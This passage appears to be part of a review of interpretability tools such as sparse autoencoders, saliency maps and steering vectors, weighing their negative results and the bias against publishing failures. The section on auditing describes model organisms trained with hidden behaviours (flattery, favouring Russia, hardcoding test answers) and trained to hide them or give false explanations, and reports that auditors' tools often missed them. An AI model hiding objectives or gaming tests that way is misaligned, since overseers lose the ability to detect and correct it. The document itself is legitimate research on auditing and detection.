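The relationship is real but weak, and it depended on the type of SAE. It was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token and absent among those with several hundred. When the team steered only with latents picked by its confidence criterion, tau fell to 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. Readable descriptions are therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE will be good for steering, especially once someone has selected the latents that steer well. Wang and colleagues still consider descriptions valuable for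 other purposes, such as filtering data.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge that developers don't want a model to have, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, without damaging the model's other abilities. With an SAE, researchers can look for latents related to the unwanted knowledge and suppress them whenever they fire.

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested whether suppressing SAE latents could remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. Suppressing a single latent could make a model fail some of the test questions with few side effects. Suppressing several latents to cover more topics caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing method that retrains the model. Conmy belonged to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, so this negative result came from people who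 worked on SAEs themselves.

Others have since claimed better results. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), Muhamed and colleagues reported that their method outperformed leading alternatives. The method suppresses latents only when the text seems to concern the topic to be unlearned, which should reduce the damage to the model's performance on other topics.

The choice of SAE may affect such results as much as the method does. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran eight standard tests on SAEs that differed in design, sparsity and amount of training data. Results on the unlearning test varied most with these choices. A failure or success with one or two SAEs is therefore weak evidence about SAEs in general.

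### Successes that simpler methods matched

Some practical successes of SAEs also became less significant when someone tried a simpler method. Two of them, both mentioned earlier, come from Marks's own work. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, where teams looked for a model's hidden objective, the simpler method was semantic search (searching the training data by meaning). Marks concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had realised. But semantic search requires access to the training data, which outside auditors may not have.

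The other success involved Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies. Marks and his colleagues removed gender bias from a profession classifier on this dataset by picking out latents. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later worked well too.

Marks wasn't sure that SAEs were needed to discover the bias, but he was impressed that people who know about the bias can remove it without labelled examples that separate gender from profession.

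Deleting words also avoids the need for such examples, but it works only if particular words carry the bias. Marks is more concerned with cases like a model that tells people what they already believe instead of what it considers true. The two kinds of answer may look the same in all the available data, and no list of words would separate them. Marks estimated that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value, and thought most of the rest lay in cases like this. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would come up much if researchers put as much effort into creating better data as into interpretability. Bias in Bios can't settle this disagreement, because deleting words was enough there.

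### What happens when parts of an SAE are random?

The failures discussed so far concern whether SAEs are useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2026 conference paper introduced earlier, examines whether good scores show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. Some of the researchers behind it had previously designed an SAE, so they were not outsiders hostile to the method.

Their artificial data had 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They matched each SAE to the data by giving it 3,200 latents and setting it to use about 20 at once. In the more realistic version of the data, some features were thousands of times more common than others. On that version, three of the four SAE designs recovered only the 7–9% of features mentioned earlier, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An earlier version of the paper reported about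 9% without distinguishing between designs.

The SAEs explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. Under the paper's formula for frequencies, the most common 9% of features produce nearly 60% of all feature activity, so an SAE can get a good reconstruction score by learning these and approximating the rest. This weakness is worrying for safety research, since a concept such as deception might be rare.

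Unequal frequencies don't fully explain the failure. When all features were equally common, one design accounted for about two thirds of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible, and an SAE's design can matter a great deal.

Features might be easier or harder to recover from real activations than from the artificial data. The artificial features were independent, and the researchers argue that the correlations in a real model would only make recovery harder. But the artificial data was also quite crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the SAEs that the same team trained on Gemma 2 2B used between 80 and 320 latents in 2,304 dimensions.

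For real models, where nobody knows the true features, the team compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds of restricted SAE:

- In the frozen-decoder version, every latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and training adjusts only when the latents fire.
- In the frozen-encoder version, random weights largely determine when each latent fires, and training adjusts the directions and the thresholds for firing.
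- In the soft-frozen version, directions can change during training but must stay fairly close to their random starting values.

Researchers had already used random controls on other interpretability tools, including saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's decision. If a test measures what an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should do much better on it than one with random parts.

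The team used four tests. The least familiar is causal editing, which tries to change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. These are typical results on Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
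| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | not given here | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Probing accuracy with one latent | 0.70 | not given here | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The abstract's claim that the random baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is true mainly of the soft-frozen version, which isn't very random. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so they can turn by up to about 37 degrees. Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so this leaves plenty of room to learn. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing, so training did make a difference on those two tests.

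The result is most damaging for probing. Even with completely random directions, the best single latent detected concepts as accurately as the best one in a trained SAE. The researchers suggest that when an SAE has more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. A successful sparse probe is therefore little evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts. This doesn't weaken the findings of Smith and colleagues or of Kantamneni and colleagues, because they compared sparse probes with ordinary probes and didn't treat good accuracy alone as success.

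The team presents its work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The results support this reading, because a test that can't detect random parts also can't show that the fully trained SAE is bad.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They reported that SAEs trained on models with random weights also produced latents that scored well on automated interpretability. The descriptions of these latents can still be accurate, because a random network receives real text and each word produces its own pattern of activations. A latent that fires on the word "Paris" can deserve its description even if the network has learned nothing about Paris. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using the interpretability score to show that a model has learned a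 concept than against the SAEs themselves.

### Can the benchmarks tell good SAEs from bad ones?

Developers usually support new SAE designs with scores from SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. In May 2026, David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, examined six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which grew out of Marks's work on biased classifiers, measures how much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents most closely associated with that bias. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one category, such as a profession, harms detection of that category more than of others.

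Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The scores should have been nearly identical, and for some tests they were. But for one setting of TPP, the average score was 0.094, and scores varied so much that two SAEs, each tested once, would have to differ by 0.083 before one could confidently be called better.

Chanin then tested SAEs at different points in training. Scores on a good test should rise as training continues, but in some settings both SCR and TPP scores fell. On artificial data with known features, he found that SCR could even give higher scores to SAEs that had recovered the features less well.

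The other tests worked better but were unreliable for small differences. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each with different random seeds. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. A researcher who trained each variant only once could have published a winner without knowing that a different variant would have won in another run.

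The most reliable test for measuring improvements in SAEs was a version of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, which is known for its negative result. Chanin thinks the test is reliable partly because it uses so many datasets, since the original probing test used only five.

Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on as few as 5 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Many scores, including those for reconstruction and probing, were close even at 5 million tokens. But in one type of SAE, only 2% of the latents at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million, had a close match in the SAE trained on the most data. Two SAEs can therefore get similar scores while containing largely different latents, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat a latent as a concept the model uses.

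They also noticed that TPP scores barely changed with the amount of data, and took this as a sign that the ability TPP measures needs little training. Chanin's audit suggests that the test may instead measure quality too poorly to detect an improvement.

These benchmark problems are a stronger reason to doubt reported improvements in SAE design than to doubt the main negative results. Many claims that one SAE design improves on another depend on small differences, which these tests often can't measure reliably. The difference between prompting and SAEs on AxBench, a separate benchmark, is far larger.

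### A success against strong baselines

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example of a more convincing positive result. It used SAEs to find corresponding items in different formal systems, such as the same theorem written in completely different ways in two proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs). The method uses no examples of matching pairs, so there is nothing to train an ordinary probe on.

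The method runs each item through a language model, computes its SAE latents and averages them over the item's tokens. It then multiplies each latent by a weight that depends on how rare the latent is. If N is the number of items and n is the number on which the latent fires, the weight is

weight = log(N / (1 + n)),

or zero if that is negative. A latent that fires on every item gets no weight, while one that fires on only a few counts heavily. Search engines have long treated rare words in a similar way. Finally, the method ranks the candidates by how similar their weighted latents are to those of the original item.

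In one example, the task was to match a category for train stations with "RailwayStation" in another database. The model's ordinary activations ranked "RailwayStation" fifth, behind a category for car engines. The weighted latents ranked it first, and two latents about railways and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity. The latents let users see why the method chose a match, which ordinary activations don't.

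The researchers tested the method on 12 tasks. They mostly scored it by mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score that is 1 if the correct match comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The weighted latents beat the model's ordinary activations on all 12 tasks with Gemma 2 9B and on 11 with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the Gemma results for matching theorems from the proof assistant Lean 4 with those in three others.

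| Method | Isabelle | HOL Light | Metamath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations | 0.912 | 0.539 | 0.210 |
| Random dictionary with rarity weights | 0.865 | 0.349 | 0.146 |
| SAE without rarity weights | 0.882 | 0.493 | 0.095 |
| Comparing the text directly | 0.825 | 0.741 | 0.615 |
| SAE with rarity weights | 0.961 | 0.898 | 0.661 |

The random dictionary used as a control had the same size, sparsity and rarity weights as the SAE, but it did worse than ordinary activations on every task, so the gain can't come from weighting or dictionary size alone. Without the weights, the SAE also did worse than ordinary activations in most comparisons. The researchers tried several ways of improving the ordinary activations, including a similar rarity weighting, but these still did worse than the weighted SAE on most tasks.

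The largest reported gain, 0.45 on Metamath, is partly due to a very weak baseline. Comparing the text of the theorems scored 0.615, so the SAE's advantage over the best simple method was only about 0.05. On HOL Light, that advantage was larger, at 0.16. On computer code, text comparison did slightly better than the SAE.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained specifically for search, was a stronger rival. It beat the SAE method on 8 of 15 measures and scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on formal mathematics. Yang and colleagues suspect it may have memorised some of these theorems from its training data, but acknowledge that their own model may have seen them too. They also left out specialised matching programs, reasoning that each works for only one kind of system. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a program built to match medical terms, for example, would do better at that task.

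The result also fits the argument by Peng, Movva and colleagues that SAEs are better suited to tasks where nobody specifies the concepts in advance. The paper is very recent and comes from the method's inventors, so it needs outside testing like other SAE successes have had.

### Where each claim stands

| Task | First claim | Negative result | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Turning up a latent controls what a model writes | In AxBench, SAEs scored 0.165 and prompting 0.894 | Better choice of latents raises scores to around 0.5 on some layers, but prompting still does better |
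| Judging SAEs by their descriptions | SAEs with clearer latents should be more useful | Interpretability was only weakly related to steering | The relationship disappears among latents selected for steering |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes dangerous knowledge | Side effects were at least as large as with an existing method | Later methods claim to do better, but results depend heavily on the SAE |
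| Finding a hidden objective | SAEs help auditors discover it | Semantic search of the training data also worked well | The advantage is doubtful when auditors have the training data |
| Removing a known bias | People can remove it by reading latents, without special labels | Deleting gendered words also worked well | An advantage is plausible for biases that no list of words captures |
| Finding a model's concepts | Good reconstruction and clear descriptions show that an SAE has found them | Three of four designs recovered 7–9% of known features, and SAEs with random parts often scored well | The scores are not enough evidence, though training clearly helps with reconstruction and causal editing |
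| Comparing SAE designs | Standard tests show which SAE is better | Two tests failed Chanin's audit, and most measures could not separate similar SAEs | Probing on 113 datasets is the most reliable test, but small differences remain uncertain |
| Matching items across formal systems | Weighted latents beat ordinary activations | Unweighted latents mostly did worse than ordinary activations | The gain holds up against random dictionaries, but a trained search model wins on about half the measures |

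## How long did it take for failures of other interpretability tools to be reported?

Researchers began applying SAEs to language models in 2023, and the first disappointing comparisons followed about a year later. For four other well-known tools, the gap ranged from eleven months to eleven years.

| Tool | Introduced | First well-controlled failure | Wait | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
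| Saliency maps (guided backpropagation) | 2014 | 2018 | about 4 years | Google Brain |
| Feature visualisation | 2009 | 2020 | about 11 years | University of Tübingen |
| Locating facts in order to edit them | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months | Google Research and UNC Chapel Hill |
| Steering vectors | August 2023 | July 2024 | 11 months | University College London and FAR AI |

The waits seem to be getting shorter, but the table exaggerates this because a tool from 2023 can only appear in it if someone reported a failure quickly. The starting dates are also debatable. The version of feature visualisation that the Tübingen team tested dates from 2017, and counting from then would cut that wait to three years.

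### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency maps, which show the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's decision, use the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for "bird" on the image x, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which gives, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. These maps look noisy, so researchers developed variants that look cleaner. One of them, guided backpropagation, computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU along the way. The result is often a crisp outline of the bird.

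In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such outlines depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one block of layers at a time starting from the output, and recomputed the maps after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map should look very different. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

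Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser method that uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing program that uses no trained model.

With some other methods, including integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs in the map, which show whether each pixel counts for or against "bird", became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. Anyone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

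One of the testers, Been Kim, had helped develop a saliency method herself, so the criticism didn't come from hostile outsiders. Adebayo and colleagues also cite an earlier warning from 2016, when Mahendran and Vedaldi found that some methods of this type hardly distinguish one neuron from another.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, argues that the test's result depends on the images used. In a photograph with one obvious object, a map of the edges may look much like a map of what influences the classifier. The reply therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object and passed the test, since its maps differed from those of a random network. Its original failure was real, but may not mean that the method is useless.

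Random controls are now a common check for new saliency methods. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 weight test to its own maps. Gradients passed in 2018 and also did well in a 2026 test on language models, described below.

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation produces a picture of what a unit inside an image classifier responds to. It usually starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the unit more active. A simpler alternative is to find the photographs in a dataset that activate the unit most. Supporters of feature visualisation thought its synthetic pictures would be more precise. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include dogs' faces, for instance, so they can't easily show which of the two the unit responds to.

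*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used human subjects to compare synthetic feature visualizations with natural photographs, which were intended as a baseline. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

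The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 confirmed the result. Experts did no better than lay people. Even for units that looked especially easy to interpret, participants did better with photographs than with the method's pictures. Borowski and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had measured how well people could predict the activity of units in the middle of a network, so for eleven years researchers had mostly judged the method's pictures by how meaningful they looked.

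The test may have favoured photographs because the answers were photographs too. The same group's next experiment was closer to what feature visualisation was supposed to be good at. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered part of a photograph with a square in one of two places and asked 323 online participants which version would activate the unit more. Participants were right about 60% of the time without reference images, and about 67% of the time with either synthetic pictures or photographs as references.

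Photographs did better than synthetic pictures in the first experiment and equally well in the second, so the evidence that synthetic pictures explain better is weak. Researchers usually describe an SAE latent by reading the texts that activate it most, which is the language equivalent of the simpler method, showing photographs.

### Locating facts in order to edit them

In 2022, Meng and others published ROME, a method that changes a fact stored in a language model by editing the weights of one layer. They chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. For example, one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.001, and copying in activations from the original run restored some of the lost probability.

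The model is supposed to store the fact in the places where tracing recovers the most of its original output. On average, these were in the early to middle layers, and edits there worked very well, which seemed to confirm the tracing results.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this fact by fact. If tracing finds the right place to edit, editing a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. For 652 facts in the model GPT-J, it didn't. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

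One weakness of the comparison is that ROME's average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It did best when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite the noise, which closely resembles the tracing experiment and has little practical use.

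ROME still edits facts, but the explanation of why it works failed. The team suggests that causal tracing is still useful for a different question, since it may show where information passes through the model without showing where a change would be most effective. This affects many other studies, because researchers often support a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and seeing the behaviour change. The same edit might have worked just as well elsewhere. The experiments covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so results for larger models could differ.

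Later in 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its own failure on a related problem. "Fact Finding", a series of forum posts, describes the team's attempt to explain, down to individual neurons, how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team narrowed the process down to a few early layers, which combine the parts of the athlete's name and look up the sport. It ruled out some simple accounts of how the neurons do this, but couldn't find the right one and stopped there. Unlike the other failures in this section, this one didn't involve a tool losing to a baseline.

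### Steering vectors

Researchers usually compute a steering vector (the direction they add to a model's activations) as a difference in means, from pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the desired behaviour and one not. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations for the two answers, the vector is

v = mean of (a⁺ − a⁻).

Several groups published versions of this in 2023, among them the team behind *Representation Engineering*.

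In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested the recipe on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. For each question, they measured how much the model preferred the desired answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is positive if steering works as intended and negative if it pushes the model the wrong way.

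Earlier studies had reported averages over many questions, which can hide failures. For example, if the slope were 3 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, the average would be 1, which looks like a modest success even though steering backfires on half the questions. In several of the real datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

Some of this was due to features of the questions unrelated to the behaviour. On some datasets, steering worked better when the desired answer was option A, and on others when it was option B. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the options when making the vectors, so better-balanced data wouldn't have fixed the problem. The datasets that were easy to steer in Llama-2-7b were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen-1.5-14b, with a correlation of 0.77, so the problem wasn't specific to one model.

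Steering vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked when the team added instructions to the prompt, though somewhat less well on average. Every question was multiple choice, so the experiment didn't measure how often steering backfires in ordinary conversation.

Researchers now try to predict when steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the individual differences a⁺ − a⁻ point in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer form clearly separate groups. Users can check both before steering the model, so they could at least discard the least promising vectors.

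### Do the tools help auditors?

Each of these experiments tested one tool at a time. Since then, researchers have started giving auditors a choice of tools and checking which ones help them find a flaw deliberately planted in a model. Human teams played the 2025 auditing game mentioned earlier, but few people have the right skills, and no one can play again once they know the answer. The main tests of 2026 therefore use AI agents as auditors.

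In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent could chat with each model, use one extra tool and then make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Marks and Conmy, who had debated the DeepMind report on SAEs, were on the team.

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Neither SAEs nor the logit lens, which translates activations partway through a model into word predictions, helped much on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have,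 and the agent followed these false leads.

SAEs did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose latents pointed to AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools.

The agent may be partly responsible for the poor results. One model cheated at programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE revealed latents about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might have followed up on those latents.

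Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, reduced the role of the auditor's skill. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the ten. Some models learned to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten decisions, with or without a tool's output, and had to predict the rest. These are its average accuracies in per cent:

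| What the agent had | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
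| No agent: a program that searches possible rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Only the gradient methods, which are related to saliency maps, gave a consistent advantage. Asking the model directly worked best when its explanations of itself were honest. Audits that don't control for this can make a tool look useful when the auditor could have got the answer by asking.

Zhong and colleagues also checked the tools' outputs directly, without the agent. Gradient scores distinguished the information a rule used from the information it ignored with an AUC above 0.79. SAE scores had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, so a careless auditor can't explain the SAE's failure. Muhamed had earlier reported a success for SAEs in unlearning, so a prejudice against them is unlikely.

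Even the gradient methods have only a modest advantage. The last row of the table shows results from a simple program that finds rules consistent with the ten decisions and takes a vote among them. The program doesn't use the model's internals, yet it scored within 0.2 points of relevance patching when the explanations were false. However, it was given the form of the rules, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

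All these results depend on how researchers plant the flaw. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were trained less strictly not to confess. With stricter training, the same tools did worse on average than chat alone. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that the more readily a test model talks about its planted bias, the more often an auditor succeeds just by questioning it (correlation 0.79). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether results on planted behaviours carry over to those that arise naturally. A null result on one set of models is therefore weaker evidence against a tool than it might seem from the number of runs.

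### Do the failures count against the whole field?

In May 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the writer Laura Hiscott criticised attempts to explain a model's behaviour through its individual neurons and circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together). *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes the returns from more than a decade of such work as "roughly nonexistent".

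Part of the argument is theoretical. Large models are complex systems, which scientists rarely understand by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules. A model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can only grasp an explanation about a paragraph long, perhaps. Any explanation that short has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

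In the other part, Hendrycks and Hiscott list five disappointments: feature visualisation, saliency maps, SAEs and two studies of language models. In a 2021 study of BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to a clear pattern until the researchers tried a different dataset. In a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, DeepMind researchers identified components involved in one task after months of work, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

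Several times in this list, a tool produced convincing examples and then did much worse in a controlled test. That is good reason to be sceptical of a new interpretability tool presented with impressive pictures and no baseline.

But critics select their examples too, and this list leaves out the successes. It treats saliency maps as a single method that failed the random-weights test, although plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Counting saliency maps as mechanistic interpretability also stretches the term, since they highlight parts of the input and don't identify neurons or circuits. The article opens by saying that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, but the team had announced this only for fundamental research on SAEs.

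Steering vectors aren't on the list either. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering instead, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks co-wrote the paper that named the approach, and the two credit it with making models more honest and more resistant to attacks. Steering vectors are among its main tools, and Tan and colleagues had published their results ten months earlier. By the standard Hendrycks and Hiscott apply to SAEs, those results belonged on the list.

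The researchers who reported the failures mostly drew narrower conclusions. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their tests would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Hase and colleagues thought interpretability would probably help with editing models eventually. Smith and colleagues, whose SAE results are the most recent on the list, still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour.

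A reader commenting on the article accepted the list as fair but disputed the choice between the two approaches. In the reader's own study of a small language model, 13 of 15 individual SAE features had almost no effect when removed. Groups of features that were active together had up to seven times the effect of the best single feature. If this holds up, the reader has used a tool from the criticised approach to find the kind of larger pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to look for. However, this is one informal report by the person who ran the study.

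The theoretical argument is strongest against the goal of explaining a whole model, which Google DeepMind's team gave up later in 2025. It is weaker against smaller goals. For example, it is useful for an auditor to learn which three of ten pieces of information drive a decision. That explanation fits in one sentence, and in *Pando*, gradient methods made it easier to find.

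## How far could unpublished failures distort the picture of which tools work?

Everyone who judges interpretability tools, including critics, relies mostly on published results. How much this misleads them depends on how many failures went unpublished, which nobody has counted. Researchers in several other fields have estimated what is missing from their own literature, and their estimates give a first idea of how large the distortion can be.

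### What psychologists and political scientists found

One approach is to compare ordinary papers with Registered Reports, which journals accept on the basis of their question and methods before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 71 Registered Reports in psychology with that in 152 ordinary papers. The results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

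Publication bias may not explain the whole gap. In ordinary papers, researchers can also adjust an analysis until it gives the result they hoped for, and they may prefer Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt. *Preregistration in practice* cites two other comparisons with smaller gaps, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. But the first group in each also included studies that had only filed a plan in advance, so their publication could still depend on the result.

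Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to classify the abstracts of almost 40,000 political science articles that used statistics. About 94% reported at least one statistically significant result, and fewer than 2% reported only null results.

To judge how odd this is, they worked out how many null results there should be. They assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses are true, that a test has a 25% chance of detecting a true effect, and that a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing anyway. The probability that a single test finds nothing is then

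1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80.

If each of a study's five independent tests has an 80% chance of finding no significant result, the chance that all five find none is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If such studies make up a third of all studies but less than 2% of published ones, each must have a very small chance of being published. Briggs and colleagues estimate that chance at about 3.8%. Their model assumes that studies with a significant result are always published, so those studies are about 26 times as likely to be published as studies without one. Other plausible assumptions give factors of roughly 10 to 100.

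This is much more than the factor of 3 in the TESS survey experiments, where Franco and colleagues followed each study individually. Part of the difference may come from how the two teams counted. Briggs and colleagues don't count a study as null if it finds nothing on its main question but its abstract highlights a significant side result. Their factor therefore combines unpublished studies with studies their authors presented as successes.

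### The closest comparison to interpretability

Psychologists and political scientists mostly ask whether an effect exists, while interpretability researchers often ask whether a new tool does better than an older one. Researchers who use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow often ask the same question. Engineers already have standard numerical programs for these equations, so a machine learning solver is attractive mainly for its speed.

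McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 articles that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard program. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning was faster, four reported that it was slower, and two reported similar or mixed results.

McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 comparisons were fair. A standard program runs much faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer, so a fair test compares speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal speed. The standard program must also be efficient for the problem. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one of these rules. The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

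When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard program won seven. One solver reported as up to 1,000 times faster was actually ten times slower. Another was 7 times faster, not 1,000. If three in ten of all 60 weak comparisons held up when rerun, about 32 of the 76 claims, or 42%, would be real. But the ten came mostly from highly cited articles on simpler problems, so the true figure could be quite different.

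Weak baselines can make failures look like successes, but they don't explain why so few authors report failures. McGreivy and Hakim also examined a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

They also looked at 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a method that specialists know to be slower than standard programs. Only 8% of these abstracts mentioned relative speed, compared with 80% in the group of 76. The two groups are not directly comparable, because an article had to report a speed comparison to be among the 76. Only seven of the 60 reported one anywhere, and five of those seven included it in the abstract, which is close to the 80%. The stronger evidence of biased reporting is that the other 53 left out the comparison, although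 some authors may have thought it too well known to mention. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting but not proof.

Of the three fields, this one is the most like interpretability, because in both the inventors of a method usually choose the baseline and can often rerun an experiment until it works. But fluid researchers can check a solver's answer against a more accurate solution. Interpretability researchers lack such a check, so weak tests may be harder to spot. On the other hand, they can post failures on forums that their colleagues read. Given these differences, the figures of 93% and 79% are a warning about what can happen in interpretability rather than an estimate of what has happened there.

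### A worked example

A simple model shows how missing failures and weak baselines combine. Suppose a tool truly beats strong baselines on a share p of the tasks people try. Researchers publish a success with probability a and a failure with probability b. The share of published results that are successes is then

s = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

Suppose a tool works on 20% of tasks, and researchers publish 80% of its successes but only 10% of its failures. If they test it on 1,000 tasks, it succeeds on 200 and fails on 800, so they publish 160 successes and 80 failures. Successes then make up 67% of the 240 published results, compared with 20% of all results.

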